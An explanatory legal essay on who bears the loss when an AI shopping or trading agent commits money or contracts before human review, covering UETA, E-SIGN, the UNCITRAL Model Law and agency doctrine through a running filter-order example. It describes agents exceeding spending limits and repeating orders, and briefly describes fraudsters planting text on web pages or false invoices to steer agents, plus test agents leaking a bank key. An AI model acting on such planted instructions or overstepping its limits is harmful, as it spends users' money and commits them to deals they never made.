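# Liability and governance when an AI agent commits money or contracts before review

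## The parties, the stages and an example

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Many of those steps are harmless, like searching a catalogue or drafting an email, but others are payments, orders and contracts. An agent with access to a bank card, a purchasing account or a brokerage account can spend its user's money or accept terms in its user's name when no one is watching. When such a deal goes wrong, the law has to settle whether the contract binds the user, whether the user can get out of it, and who pays if not. Programs have traded securities without human review for decades, so securities regulators have gone further and require automatic limits on the orders a program can send and a means of stopping it.

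Agents that buy things became a mass-market product in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, Meta launched Muse, which it calls "a secure, private personal AI agent" (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent, that a quarter of them used it daily, and that they used it most for shopping, with an average purchase above $200 (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI made dots, a rival set of assistants that take on standing tasks, available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Customers of the US broker Robinhood can also connect an AI agent that trades for them. Agents still make only a small share of purchases. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg,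 2026) reports that in a Black Friday sample by the fraud-prevention firm Accertify, agents placed orders at 55% of the online retailers but made well under 1% of the purchases, and that they accounted for under 0.5% of the transactions the payments company Adyen handled over the same long weekend. But their use is growing fast. Across the merchant network of Forter, another fraud-prevention firm, agent-placed orders that week ran at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, and Muse placed about half of them (*Agentic BFCM*, 2026).

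### The parties

Every transaction an AI agent makes has a user and a counterparty, and usually several firms in between. The user is the person or firm the agent acts for, and whose money or name it commits. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, such as a seller, an airline or another trader. The developer makes the model or the agent, and the platform gives the agent access to accounts, shops or markets. A payment provider, such as a bank, a card network or a payment processor, moves the money. In a securities deal, a broker passes the user's order to the market.

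One company often fills two of these roles. Meta, for example, develops Muse and runs the service through which Muse shops, while Stripe processes the payments. Osmonbekov reported that Meta plans to charge sellers a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, so Meta will have an interest in the sale going through, regardless of what the user later thinks of it.

The counterparty may not know that it is dealing with an agent. Some agents, including ChatGPT's and Google's, check out through a commerce protocol, a shared technical standard through which the store gives the agent access to its checkout. Muse and xAI's Grok instead use the store's ordinary web pages, where they fill the basket, type in the address and pay as a shopper would. In the week of 23 November, 80% of the agent orders that Forter counted came through store pages, up from 15% in early September. Those orders can look much like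 other bot traffic to a store's software. The seller may also have its own agent. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for dealings between customers' agents and sellers' agents.

### From instruction to review

For example, a firm tells its AI agent to buy 400 filters at $12 each, for a total of $4,800. At 2 a.m. the agent orders 4,000 instead, for $48,000, and staff don't notice until 9 a.m.

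The transaction starts with an instruction (400 filters, $12). The agent then chooses the supplier, product, quantity and terms. The commitment is the point at which a contract forms, or after which nobody can freely withdraw the order or the payment. Payment usually follows, though a business buying on credit may not pay for weeks. Then the supplier delivers. The equivalent for securities is settlement, when the shares and the money change hands, in the US normally one business day after the trade. Review is the stage in which a person examines this particular transaction. General permission in advance ("restock whenever we run low") does not count as review, because the people who gave it had not seen an order for 4,000.

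Review can come at almost any point in that sequence. An online shopper reviews the basket between choice and commitment, before pressing the button. If a purchasing clerk reviewed the filter order at that point, the clerk could correct the extra zero in a few seconds without involving anyone outside the firm. If the clerk finds the error at 9 a.m., after the order has been placed, the clerk can no longer correct it alone. The firm then needs the supplier's agreement, a legal ground for undoing the contract, or a right to a refund from the payment provider.

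During those seven hours, the supplier may also have packed the filters, turned away another buyer or ordered replacement stock, relying on an order that looked fine. Undoing the deal would then shift a loss onto a firm that made no mistake. Late review also changes the evidence. A clerk who approved 4,000 filters could explain afterwards what she believed she was approving. If nobody checked the order before it was placed, the two sides have to work out what anyone intended from the instruction, the agent's logs and the order itself.

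*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) makes the same point about payments. According to Wagman, payment systems assume that a person decides to buy something when they pay for it, and this assumption fails once users approve instructions instead of transactions. Some agents still need approval to buy. US subscribers approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Wagman expects approval of each purchase to disappear, because an agent that needs a click every time only makes checkout faster. Consumers seem less keen. In an Accenture survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries, which Lichtenberg cites, 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping. The published counts of agent-placed orders do not separate those a person approved at the last step from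 those nobody saw, so it is hard to say how many purchases go through without review.

The loss from the filter order is also less than the order's full price. The firm wanted 400 of the filters, so the sum in dispute is the price of the other 3,600, or $43,200. The loss may be smaller still, because the firm has the extra filters. If the supplier takes them back for a 15% restocking fee, the mistake costs $6,480 plus shipping. If the supplier won't take them back and they fit only a machine that the firm is about to scrap, the mistake may cost nearly the whole $43,200.

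In Wagman's own example, a user asks an agent to plan a family holiday on a budget of $5,000, and the agent keeps to the budget. But it books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. Each seller delivers exactly what the agent ordered, and a price check would have passed every item. The filter supplier might question an order ten times the usual size if it has dealt with the firm before, but the airline cannot tell that the family meant a different weekend.

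### Four kinds of failure

Limits, misreadings, deception and runaway repetition are different problems with different remedies, though any of them could leave the firm with the same $48,000 bill.

The simplest case is an agent that exceeds a limit. The firm set a limit of 400 and the agent ordered 4,000. The order may still go through, because the limit may appear only in the agent's instructions and not also as a cap in the payment system. A company card with a $50,000 ceiling would allow this order.

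An agent can also misread an instruction while staying within its limits. Suppose the firm wrote only "buy 400", with a ceiling of $50,000, and the supplier sells filters in cartons of ten. The agent orders 400 cartons instead of 400 filters. The holiday is also a failure of this kind, and the evidence suggests that such failures are common. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that Visa sent 22 personal agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many of the agents misunderstood the shopper's preferences or did not ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

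Agents were also unreliable in broader tests. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks in realistically messy workspaces, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of attempts. 林 (2026), in *頂尖AI代理處理日常瑣事力不從心 測試顯示失敗率破三成*, reports that when the researchers had the same model repeat a task three times under identical conditions, it succeeded all three times in fewer than half the cases. One good purchase is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good, and a weak reason for a user to stop checking. In an invoice task, agents recommended duplicate or wrong payments in 40.3% of attempts. A bookkeeper who reads the recommendations can strike out a duplicate, but an agent with standing permission to pay would have sent the money.

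A third party may deliberately deceive the agent. A fraudster might plant text on a web page saying the minimum order is 4,000 filters, or email the agent a false invoice with a new account number. 張 (2026) reported in *日常生活成AI最大考驗？* that the ShellBench workspaces contained phishing attempts and that some tasks included potentially malicious instructions. In one task, the agents failed to recognise and withhold a sensitive bank key in 18.6% of attempts. The wrongdoer ought to pay for the loss, but the victim can seldom find a wrongdoer who has the money.

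An agent can also repeat an error quickly. Suppose a fault hides the supplier's confirmation, so the agent treats its order for 400 filters as failed and places it again. Ten such orders total 4,000 filters. Each order matches the instruction, so a check of individual orders would find nothing wrong. If the agent repeated the order once a minute from 2 a.m. until staff arrived at 9, it would place 420 orders worth $2,016,000. Securities regulators worry most about this kind of failure because a trading program can send orders far faster than one a minute.

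### The legal status of software

Whatever causes a loss, the AI agent cannot be held liable for it, because software is not a legal person. A legal person is one that the law treats as able to own property, owe debts and appear in court. Human beings and bodies such as companies qualify. *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, according to which an AI wallet cannot own property, take on obligations or bear liability under US law, and no court can impose damages on it. The money in the wallet belongs to the user, or to a firm that holds it for the user.

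English law starts from the same position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, clarifies how English law applies to new technology. It published a legal statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, as Fountain Court reported in *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The drafters reasoned that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility must lie with people and companies. They concluded that English law can generally deal with such harms without a new regime for AI, according to the law firm Freshfields. The statement is neither a statute nor a judgment, and it covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. Judges have said little on the subject so far, as Mills & Reeve notes in *FutureProof* (2026).

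A legislature could make software a legal person, as legislatures did with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the EU never enacted it. The status would probably not help a supplier or a user with $43,200 of unwanted filters. A company can pay its debts because investors and customers put money into it. An agent that was a legal person but had no money could not pay anyone, and if the law required it to hold assets or insurance, some person or firm would have to supply them.

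So a person or a firm has to bear the loss. For a mistake within the spending limit, Wagman lists five candidates: the user who gave an ambiguous instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the seller whose agent extracted worse terms, the platform that ranked the options and the payment provider that executed the transaction. Wagman adds that no rule today determines which of them bears the loss. That seems too strong, because contract, agency and payments law all contain rules that move losses from one party to another, even if few courts have yet applied them to AI agents. Until one of those rules is applied, the loss stays with whoever is already out of pocket. The firm has to seek a refund if the supplier charged its card at 2 a.m., but the supplier has to seek payment if it shipped the filters on 30 days' credit.

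## When a program's act counts as its user's act

To collect $48,000 for the filters, the supplier has to show that the 2 a.m. order was the firm's act, though nobody at the firm typed it or saw it. Attribution is the legal rule that treats what a program did as the act of a particular person. Without it, nobody would owe the supplier for the order, because software cannot owe money. Even after attributing the order to the firm, a court could find that the firm doesn't have to pay, either because the supplier never accepted the order or because the firm has grounds to cancel it for mistake.

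The oldest of these rules date from around 2000, when their drafters were thinking of computers that reordered parts as stock ran low. They still cover the filter order well, but they are less clear about an agent that does something its user never had in mind.

### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

In most of the US, the rules come from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. The Conference drafts statutes, but they have no force in a state until its legislature enacts them. In June 2021, Illinois became the 49th state to enact UETA, leaving only New York without it, according to DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021). States can change the wording, but many provisions stay the same. For example, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*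 repeats UETA's section on automated contracts almost word for word.

UETA stops courts from rejecting a contract merely because it is electronic, and leaves the rest of contract law unchanged. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. A supplier that takes orders through a website has agreed to electronic dealing, and the text doesn't require it to have agreed specifically to deal with a program. UETA covers sales of goods but not bank transfers, so it bears on whether the firm owes the supplier $48,000, but not on whether a bank must refund the money.

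Section 2 defines an automated transaction as one carried out at least partly by electronic means, where no human checks the actions or records of at least one side "in the ordinary course". The drafters give the example of a person who orders books from a website that takes and confirms the order automatically. A purchase that a shopper approves on screen is therefore an automated transaction if no one at the store checks it. The words "in the ordinary course" refer to how a business normally works, so a firm whose agent usually orders without review could not take one order outside the definition by showing that a manager sometimes glances at the log.

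An electronic agent, also defined in section 2, is a program or other automated tool that can start a transaction or answer an electronic message on its own, "without review or action by an individual". The definition is broad enough to cover Muse as well as the stock systems of 1999. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI shopping agents can probably enter into binding transactions on a person's behalf. The word "agent" is misleading here because in agency law an agent is a person with the power to bind someone else, whereas UETA's drafters described an electronic agent as a machine with "a tool function". They wrote that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own.

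Section 9 contains the rule on attribution, and at first sight it is circular. An electronic record, such as an order, is "attributable to a person if it was the act of the person". The official comment gives the rule its content. A person's acts include those of the person's human agents and also those of the person's electronic agents. The drafters gave three examples of purchase orders that count as a person's own:

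- The person types their name on an emailed order.
- An employee with authority types the person's name on it.
- The person's computer issues the order, having been programmed to buy goods when it receives stock information "within particular parameters".

The filter order resembles the third example but doesn't match it exactly, because the computer in that example did what its owner had programmed it to do. The firm could argue that 4,000 was outside its parameters, so the order was no more its act than an order from an employee who lacked authority. A supplier's lawyer would reply that section 9 probably doesn't support that reading, because the drafters mentioned authority only for the employee.

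The supplier has the stronger argument. A tool has no authority to exceed, and whoever is responsible for a tool's results is responsible for the bad ones too. UETA also deals with errors separately, in section 10, which would rarely apply if a mistaken order never counted as the user's. But section 9 leaves the existing law of attribution in place, so a court could also look to agency law.

A party can prove attribution under section 9 "in any manner", including by showing that a security procedure, such as a password or an encryption key, worked as intended. The drafters expected such evidence to matter when a business blames a hacker. If an intruder steals the firm's password and orders 4,000 filters, the order is not the firm's act. The case is harder when a fraudster plants a false minimum order on a web page and tricks the firm's agent into ordering 4,000. Because the firm's own tool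 placed the order through the firm's own account, section 9 probably attributes it to the firm, much as a firm usually answers for an order placed by a purchasing clerk who was lied to.

Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. So it doesn't matter whether the supplier's software or a night clerk accepted the filter order at 2:01 a.m. But the section provides only that a contract "may be formed". Ordinary contract law still determines whether there was an offer and an acceptance, and what the terms were.

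In the comment to section 14, the drafters wrote that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The firm intended to buy filters through a program when it set the program to work, so it needs no new intention for each order. This was the drafters' answer to the usual objection to such contracts, that nobody at the firm intended to buy 4,000 filters at the moment of the order.

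Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by a US law firm, finds a weakness in that answer, which assumes that the machine's programmer and its user want much the same thing. That was a fair assumption about a carmaker that ran its own ordering system. But a consumer AI agent's developer and user are different parties, and the developer might program the agent to favour a merchant with which it has a commercial deal. Proskauer still thinks that UETA points towards the user as responsible, and doubts that such a mismatch would be enough to shift responsibility for a transaction to the developer.

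The drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming, but they thought it conceivable that electronic agents would one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison on computers that learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. If that happened, they wrote, courts could interpret the definition of electronic agent accordingly. They did not explain what would follow for the user. A court could read the comment as an invitation to keep newer programs inside the definition, with the user bound as before. It could also reason that users answer for their tools because tools have no volition, and that this reason weakens as programs choose more for themselves. The first reading fits better, because the comment concerns the scope of the definition and nothing in it suggests that anyone should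 escape a contract.

### The federal statute and New York

The U.S. Congress' *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000), or E-SIGN, was passed a year after UETA and applies to interstate and foreign commerce. It defines an electronic agent almost as UETA does, but specifies that the agent acts without human review "at the time of the action or response". The program that placed the filter order was therefore still an electronic agent, even though staff read the log at 9 a.m.

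Under section 101(h) of the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (E-SIGN), codified at 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents took part in forming it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not define "legally attributable", so the supplier cannot win on E-SIGN alone and must find a rule of attribution elsewhere, usually in state law. That is straightforward in 49 states, because E-SIGN lets a state displace its general rules by enacting UETA in the approved form.

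New York has neither UETA's section 9 nor its section 14. Justia's *Electronic Signatures and Records Act* (2024) lists the five terms that New York's statute defines, and "electronic agent" is not one of them. The New York State Senate's *Use of electronic signatures* (2014) gives an electronic signature the same effect as a handwritten one, but a person must execute or adopt the electronic signature "with the intent to sign the record". This could matter to the filter supplier because US sales law generally requires a signed record before a court will enforce a sale of goods for $500 or more. The firm could argue that nobody intended to sign an order for 4,000 filters. The supplier would reply that the firm adopted the agent's signature in advance when it gave the agent a purchasing account. New York's statute defines a signature as UETA does, but it lacks UETA's comment on the self-ordering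 computer, which answers the firm's argument.

A New York court would probably reach the same result on different legal grounds. Proskauer suggests that the court could apply E-SIGN's provision on electronic agents or draw on UETA and its comments, and notes that a state appellate court has already treated E-SIGN's equal treatment of electronic contracts as part of New York law. The firm concedes that the law on electronic agents may be less settled there than elsewhere.

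### The UN convention and the Model Law

Most international work has come from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts treaties and model statutes. Article 12 of its 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts is much like section 14. It provides that a contract between an automated system and a person, or between two automated systems, is not invalid merely because no human being reviewed each step. The convention was in force in 18 countries by mid-2024, and more than 30 had written its main provisions into their own law, according to UNCITRAL (2025) in the guide to its newer Model Law on Automated Contracting. Article 12 does not identify the person for whom the system acts, but its drafters assumed that one of the parties, or somebody acting for that party, had programmed or operated the system.

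UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law in July 2024 to deal with systems that third parties build and run. It covers any computer system that can act without requiring human review, whether or not the same input always produces the same output. The drafters did not use the words "autonomous" and "decision", to avoid implying that software has a will of its own.

Article 7 sets out a fixed order of rules for attributing a system's actions. If the parties have agreed on a procedure, that procedure governs. The firm and its supplier might agree that an order above 1,000 units counts as the firm's only after a named buyer confirms it by telephone. Without that call, the order for the 4,000 filters would not count as the firm's, and the supplier would have shipped them at its own risk. The rules of an online marketplace can also supply the procedure if both sides have accepted them.

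Without an agreed procedure, the law attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if that person does not know what the system did. Under Article 7, a court may not refuse attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". An order for 4,000 therefore remains the firm's act even if the firm proves that it never expected the order. The fact that the order was unexpected may still help the firm after attribution, under the law of mistake or under Article 8, an optional provision on when the other side may not rely on an unexpected action.

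While UNCITRAL was drafting the Model Law, some participants proposed a rule for determining a party's state of mind when a machine has acted for it. The rule would have based this on the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation, which is close to UETA's "programing and use". The Commission omitted the rule because countries differ too much in what they require a party to intend or know, and it left the matter to judges. The Model Law therefore identifies the person behind the order without establishing that the person intended it.

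A model law is not binding until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended this one to all states in December 2024. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner wrote in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (May 2026) that legislation would probably take time because legislators have more pressing business, and they named no country that had enacted the model law.

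### User, platform and developer

"The person who uses the system" is easy to identify when a firm runs its own purchasing software, but harder to identify when one company trains the model, a second hosts the agent and connects it to shops, and a customer types in an instruction. UNCITRAL's guide directs courts to the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and the particular action, and who benefited. Courts may also consider the nature and purpose of the contract and the customs of the trade.

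Suppose the filter firm used an agent like Muse, where one company is both developer and platform. The firm decided to have the agent buy filters, set the figure of 400 and received the goods. The company controlled nearly everything about how the agent interpreted that figure, and it may earn a fee from the seller. Control was therefore split and both benefited, but the other factors point to the firm. The firm wanted the filters and the company did not, and a supplier would ordinarily expect to be dealing with the buyer of the goods. The words "for that purpose" also support attributing the order to the firm, because it used the system to buy filters, while the company used it to sell a service. A court should attribute the order to the firm, and the guide expressly leaves open any claim the firm may then have against the company.

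The answer could change if the agent, while buying the filters, also signed the firm up to one of the platform's own paid services because the platform had programmed it to promote that service. The firm never used the agent for that, and the platform controlled the action and gained from it. Most of the factors would then favour treating the sign-up as the platform's act, so there would be no contract, because the platform can't contract with itself. Steering the firm towards a supplier that pays a higher fee is a less extreme version of the same conduct. In that case, the firm gets filters it asked for, and its complaint is about the choice of seller.

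A marketplace may also provide one system that acts for both buyer and seller, so that both "use" the same software. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner propose that each party be responsible for the actions it would otherwise have taken itself, such as placing the order for the buyer and accepting it for the seller.

The firm's liability depends heavily on how widely a court reads "for that purpose". If the purpose was to buy exactly 400 filters, every error falls outside it, and the rule about unexpected outcomes never applies. If the purpose was to run the firm's affairs, the firm answers for anything the agent does, including signing a three-year warehouse lease to store the surplus. The sensible reading is between these two, and covers the general kind of transaction for which the firm put the agent to work. The purchase of 4,000 filters would fall within that purpose, but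 whether the lease does would be open to argument.

### Strict attribution and its critics

Courts have been unwilling to let businesses disown their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot told customers, as it was for the rest of its website. The case gives only limited support for attribution, because it concerned a false statement rather than an order. The airline also lost because it had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, whereas attribution under UETA and the Model Law does not depend on whether the filter firm was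 careful.

The main argument for such a strict rule is that the firm is better placed than the supplier to prevent the mistake. The firm chose the agent, wrote the instruction and could have capped the agent's spending. The supplier sees an order from a customer's account but not the instruction to buy 400. It may not know that software placed the order, since most of the agent orders that Forter counted in late November came through ordinary store pages. If the firm could disown the order by producing the instruction, suppliers would have to telephone customers before shipping or refuse agents, and careful users would lose much of the benefit of using agents.

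The objection is that a contract is supposed to rest on agreement, and it is hard to find the firm's agreement in an outcome nobody there foresaw. The problem is old, and *Spirits in the Material World*, an article on software agents in electronic commerce, lists *consensus ad idem*, or a meeting of minds, among the doctrinal difficulties. AI has made it harder. A stock system that reorders 400 filters whenever fewer than 50 remain carries out a decision that someone made, and an engineer can trace the order back to that decision. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that it may be difficult to explain an AI system's action or to trace it to the will of a particular party. On this view, "programing and use" is a fiction, because the user knows nothing of the programming and did no more than write one sentence about 400 filters.

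The objection is weaker than it seems because contract law in the US and England depends mainly on what a party's conduct would reasonably convey to the other side, not on private intention. People are bound, for example, by terms they signed without reading. The filter supplier reasonably took the order as written, and tracing the agent's reasoning would not change that. The objection also leaves open how a court should allocate the loss. If the order is nobody's act, the supplier that packed 4,000 filters overnight bears the loss caused by software it neither chose nor could inspect.

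The objection has more force where the supplier should have noticed that something was wrong. A reasonable supplier that has sold the firm 400 filters every month for five years might well question an order for 4,000 at 2 a.m., and the case for protecting that supplier is much weaker. The Model Law's optional Article 8 deals with this situation directly, while UETA leaves it to the law of mistake. The objection is also stronger in cases like the warehouse lease, where the user did not intend any transaction of that kind. There the objection concerns the limits of the task the user gave the agent, and no longer whether software can express anyone's will.

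### Contract terms in place of legislation

Businesses that don't want to wait for legislation can set their own rule by contract. The European Law Institute (ELI), an association of lawyers that proposes reforms, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025 and is now working with UNCITRAL on terms for contracts between businesses. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, who lead the project, dated their seventh draft 28 May 2026. The ELI's governing bodies had not approved this working draft.

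Like Article 7, the draft starts from the rule that each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. It then departs from strict attribution by offering four options for an "unexpected outcome". Under Option A, the user is not bound. Option B lets the user object promptly, after which the two sides review the action and may agree to release the user. Under Options C and D, a user who does not want to be bound must give prompt notice. Option C also lets the user accept the unexpected deal by giving notice, while Option D binds a user who stays silent.

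Much depends on which of the draft's three definitions of "unexpected" applies. The first covers actions outside the parameters in the parties' contract. If the firm and its supplier had agreed on a ceiling of 1,000 filters per order, an order for 4,000 would be unexpected, and the supplier could have checked it against the ceiling. The second covers actions that the parties could not reasonably have expected, given the nature of the system. This could work against users of unreliable agents. Since the best model in Ewington-Pitsos's tests fails more than a third of everyday tasks, a supplier can argue that a botched order is to be expected. The third covers departures from the parameters or objectives that the user set. It would release the firm because of an instruction to buy 400 that the supplier may never have seen, which would remove most of the protection that strict attribution provides.

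Option C, combined with that third definition, would also let the firm speculate at the supplier's expense. If the price of filters rose from $12 to $15 between 2 a.m. and 9 a.m., the firm could accept the order and gain $10,800 on the 3,600 filters it never meant to buy. If the price fell to $9, it could give notice and leave the supplier with the loss. Option D has the same flaw, since the firm can keep a good bargain by staying silent. Option B avoids it because the supplier has to agree before the firm is released, but this leaves the firm with little more than a right to ask for release. A supplier negotiating these terms would do best to insist on the first definition, with a ceiling that its own software can check before shipping.

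## When an agent goes beyond its instructions

If a purchasing clerk had ordered the 4,000 filters, the supplier's claim would depend on whether she had authority to bind the firm. Neither UETA's section 14 nor Article 7 of the Model Law contains such a test for programs. Some legal scholars think the test should apply to them, because an AI agent that chooses suppliers and accepts terms does much the same work as the clerk. Others think it should not, because they see the program as equipment, like a fax machine, and a court would not ask whether a fax machine had authority to send an order.

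### If a clerk had placed the order

In agency law, one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. According to *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to her, that the principal wants her to act as she does. A clerk told to buy 400 filters has no actual authority to buy 4,000. But if her manager wrote only "buy 400" and she reasonably read that as 400 cartons of ten, she had actual authority for the larger order, and the firm bears the cost of its ambiguous instruction.

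The clerk can also bind the firm through apparent authority. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that this depends on whether the supplier, rather than the clerk, reasonably believes that the clerk has authority. That belief must come from something the firm did, so the clerk's own assurances are not enough.

DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compares two cases about whether a company is bound by commitments it did not authorise. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company's agent hired singers for recitals that demonstrated how faithful its recordings were. The company had authorised him to promise only fees that depended on each recital's revenue, but he promised unconditional fees, which were standard in the trade. The singers did not know about this limit, and the court held the company liable. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man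 who had an e-mail address at Recovery Express but held no position there bought scrap railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost, because an e-mail address shows some association with a company but not the power to buy railcars for it.

Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If the firm withdraws the clerk's permission on Monday without telling the supplier, her order on Tuesday may still bind it. The firm can also become liable by staying silent. If staff see the order, know that the supplier is about to pack it and do nothing, the firm may be liable for what the supplier spends in reliance on the order.

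A principal can also adopt an unauthorised deal later. Lawyers call this ratification. DeMott's *Ratification* describes it as a unilateral expression of assent, after which the deal binds the principal as if the agent had had actual authority from the start. The principal must know the material facts and must accept the whole transaction or none of it.

If the clerk had no authority of either kind and the firm doesn't ratify, the supplier can sue the clerk. By ordering in the firm's name, she implicitly promised that she had authority to do so, and she owes damages for breaking that promise even if she acted in good faith. If the supplier would have made $3 on each of the 4,000 filters, she owes $12,000. She also has a duty to follow the firm's lawful instructions, so if the firm has to pay for the filters because she had apparent authority, it may have a claim against her. In both cases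 there is a person to sue, though few clerks could pay either sum.

### The instrument view

Section 1.04 of the Restatement deals with who counts as a person, and its comment treats a computer program as an instrumentality of whoever uses it. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, classes a program with typewriters and calculators. If it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty equipment. She rejects the comparison with an employee on a "frolic", who is pursuing his own business and whose employer is not liable for his wrongs. The comment describes programs as they are now, so it leaves room for a different answer later.

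Judges had taken a similar view of computers decades earlier. The best-known decision is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company, a Corporation v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), from the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969 for non-payment. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' cover and told State Farm's local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or the time of payment. State Farm's computer then reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m., some 45 minutes before the crash.

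State Farm argued that it had never decided to cover the accident and that the reinstatement was the unavoidable result of a computer's processes. The judges wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held State Farm to the policy.

The case supports the instrument view less than that sentence suggests. The court found that State Farm had waived its right to refuse cover, because several of its employees knew about the accident by 6 October and the company still posted the policy on 10 October. The judges also blamed the error on staff who had left out facts. They did not have to decide what happens when the program makes a mistake although the staff made none, as when a manager correctly writes "400" and the agent orders 4,000. They reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions its programmers supply, which is much less true of an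 AI agent than of an insurer's computer in 1969.

### The agency view

Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law could treat a program as its user's agent without making it a person. Roman law similarly allowed enslaved people, who had no legal personality, to make contracts that bound their owners. In *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), Lauren Scholz proposed treating programs as "constructive agents" in contract formation. She doubted that a vague instruction shows enough intention to support whatever the program then agrees to.

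Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies agency law mainly to the relationship between the user and the AI agent. The agent may know more than the user and has discretion over how to act. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on software that acts quickly and is hard to interpret. His argument is more relevant to supervising an agent than to deciding whether the filter supplier gets paid.

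Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, expects courts to apply familiar doctrine, but thinks that the more an agent chooses, the harder it will be to say that the user agreed to the resulting deal. In one of Patel's examples, a household agent buys a suitable replacement product, but the seller's terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. If a court treats the agent as the user's instrument, the user has subscribed. If the court applies agency law instead, it could separate the product from the subscription and ask whether the seller reasonably believed that the agent had authority to accept both.

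### Where the views diverge

Under the instrument view, the order for 4,000 filters binds the firm unless the law of mistake releases it. Under the agency view, the agent had no actual authority to order 4,000, so the result depends on what the supplier had reason to believe. The supplier would point to the purchasing account that the firm gave the agent, which is much better evidence than an e-mail address because the account is for placing orders. The firm would point to any history of smaller orders. If the supplier wins, the firm owes $48,000, as it would under the instrument view. If the firm wins, the supplier has no contract and no human agent to sue. The main weakness of the agency view is that it applies the rules that release principals but has no equivalent of the agent's own liability.

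The views also differ over who has the burden of proof. A party that relies on an agent's authority normally has to prove it, and the railcar seller lost partly for lack of evidence. But if the order counts as the firm's own from the start, the firm has to prove its grounds for not being bound by it.

The agency view is more useful when an agent repeats an order, like the agent that missed the supplier's confirmation and ordered 400 filters 420 times overnight. A clerk who reasonably thought her first order had failed would have actual authority to try again, but not by the hundredth attempt. Well before then, the supplier could no longer reasonably believe the firm wanted another 400 filters. A court using agency rules could therefore hold the firm to the first few orders and release it from the rest. Under the instrument view, all 420 are the firm's orders, and the firm needs some other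 ground for undoing them.

To apply these rules to software, a court would need a substitute for the agent's "reasonable belief". It could ask what a sensible clerk with the same instruction and the same information would have believed. That avoids asking whether a program has beliefs, but the test could be hard to apply when an agent has read 200 web pages before choosing a supplier.

### A limit the supplier cannot see

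If the limit of 400 appears only in the firm's instruction to its agent, the firm is usually bound under both views. Like Edison's singers, the supplier had no reason to suspect an unusual limit, unless the size of the order should have made it suspicious.

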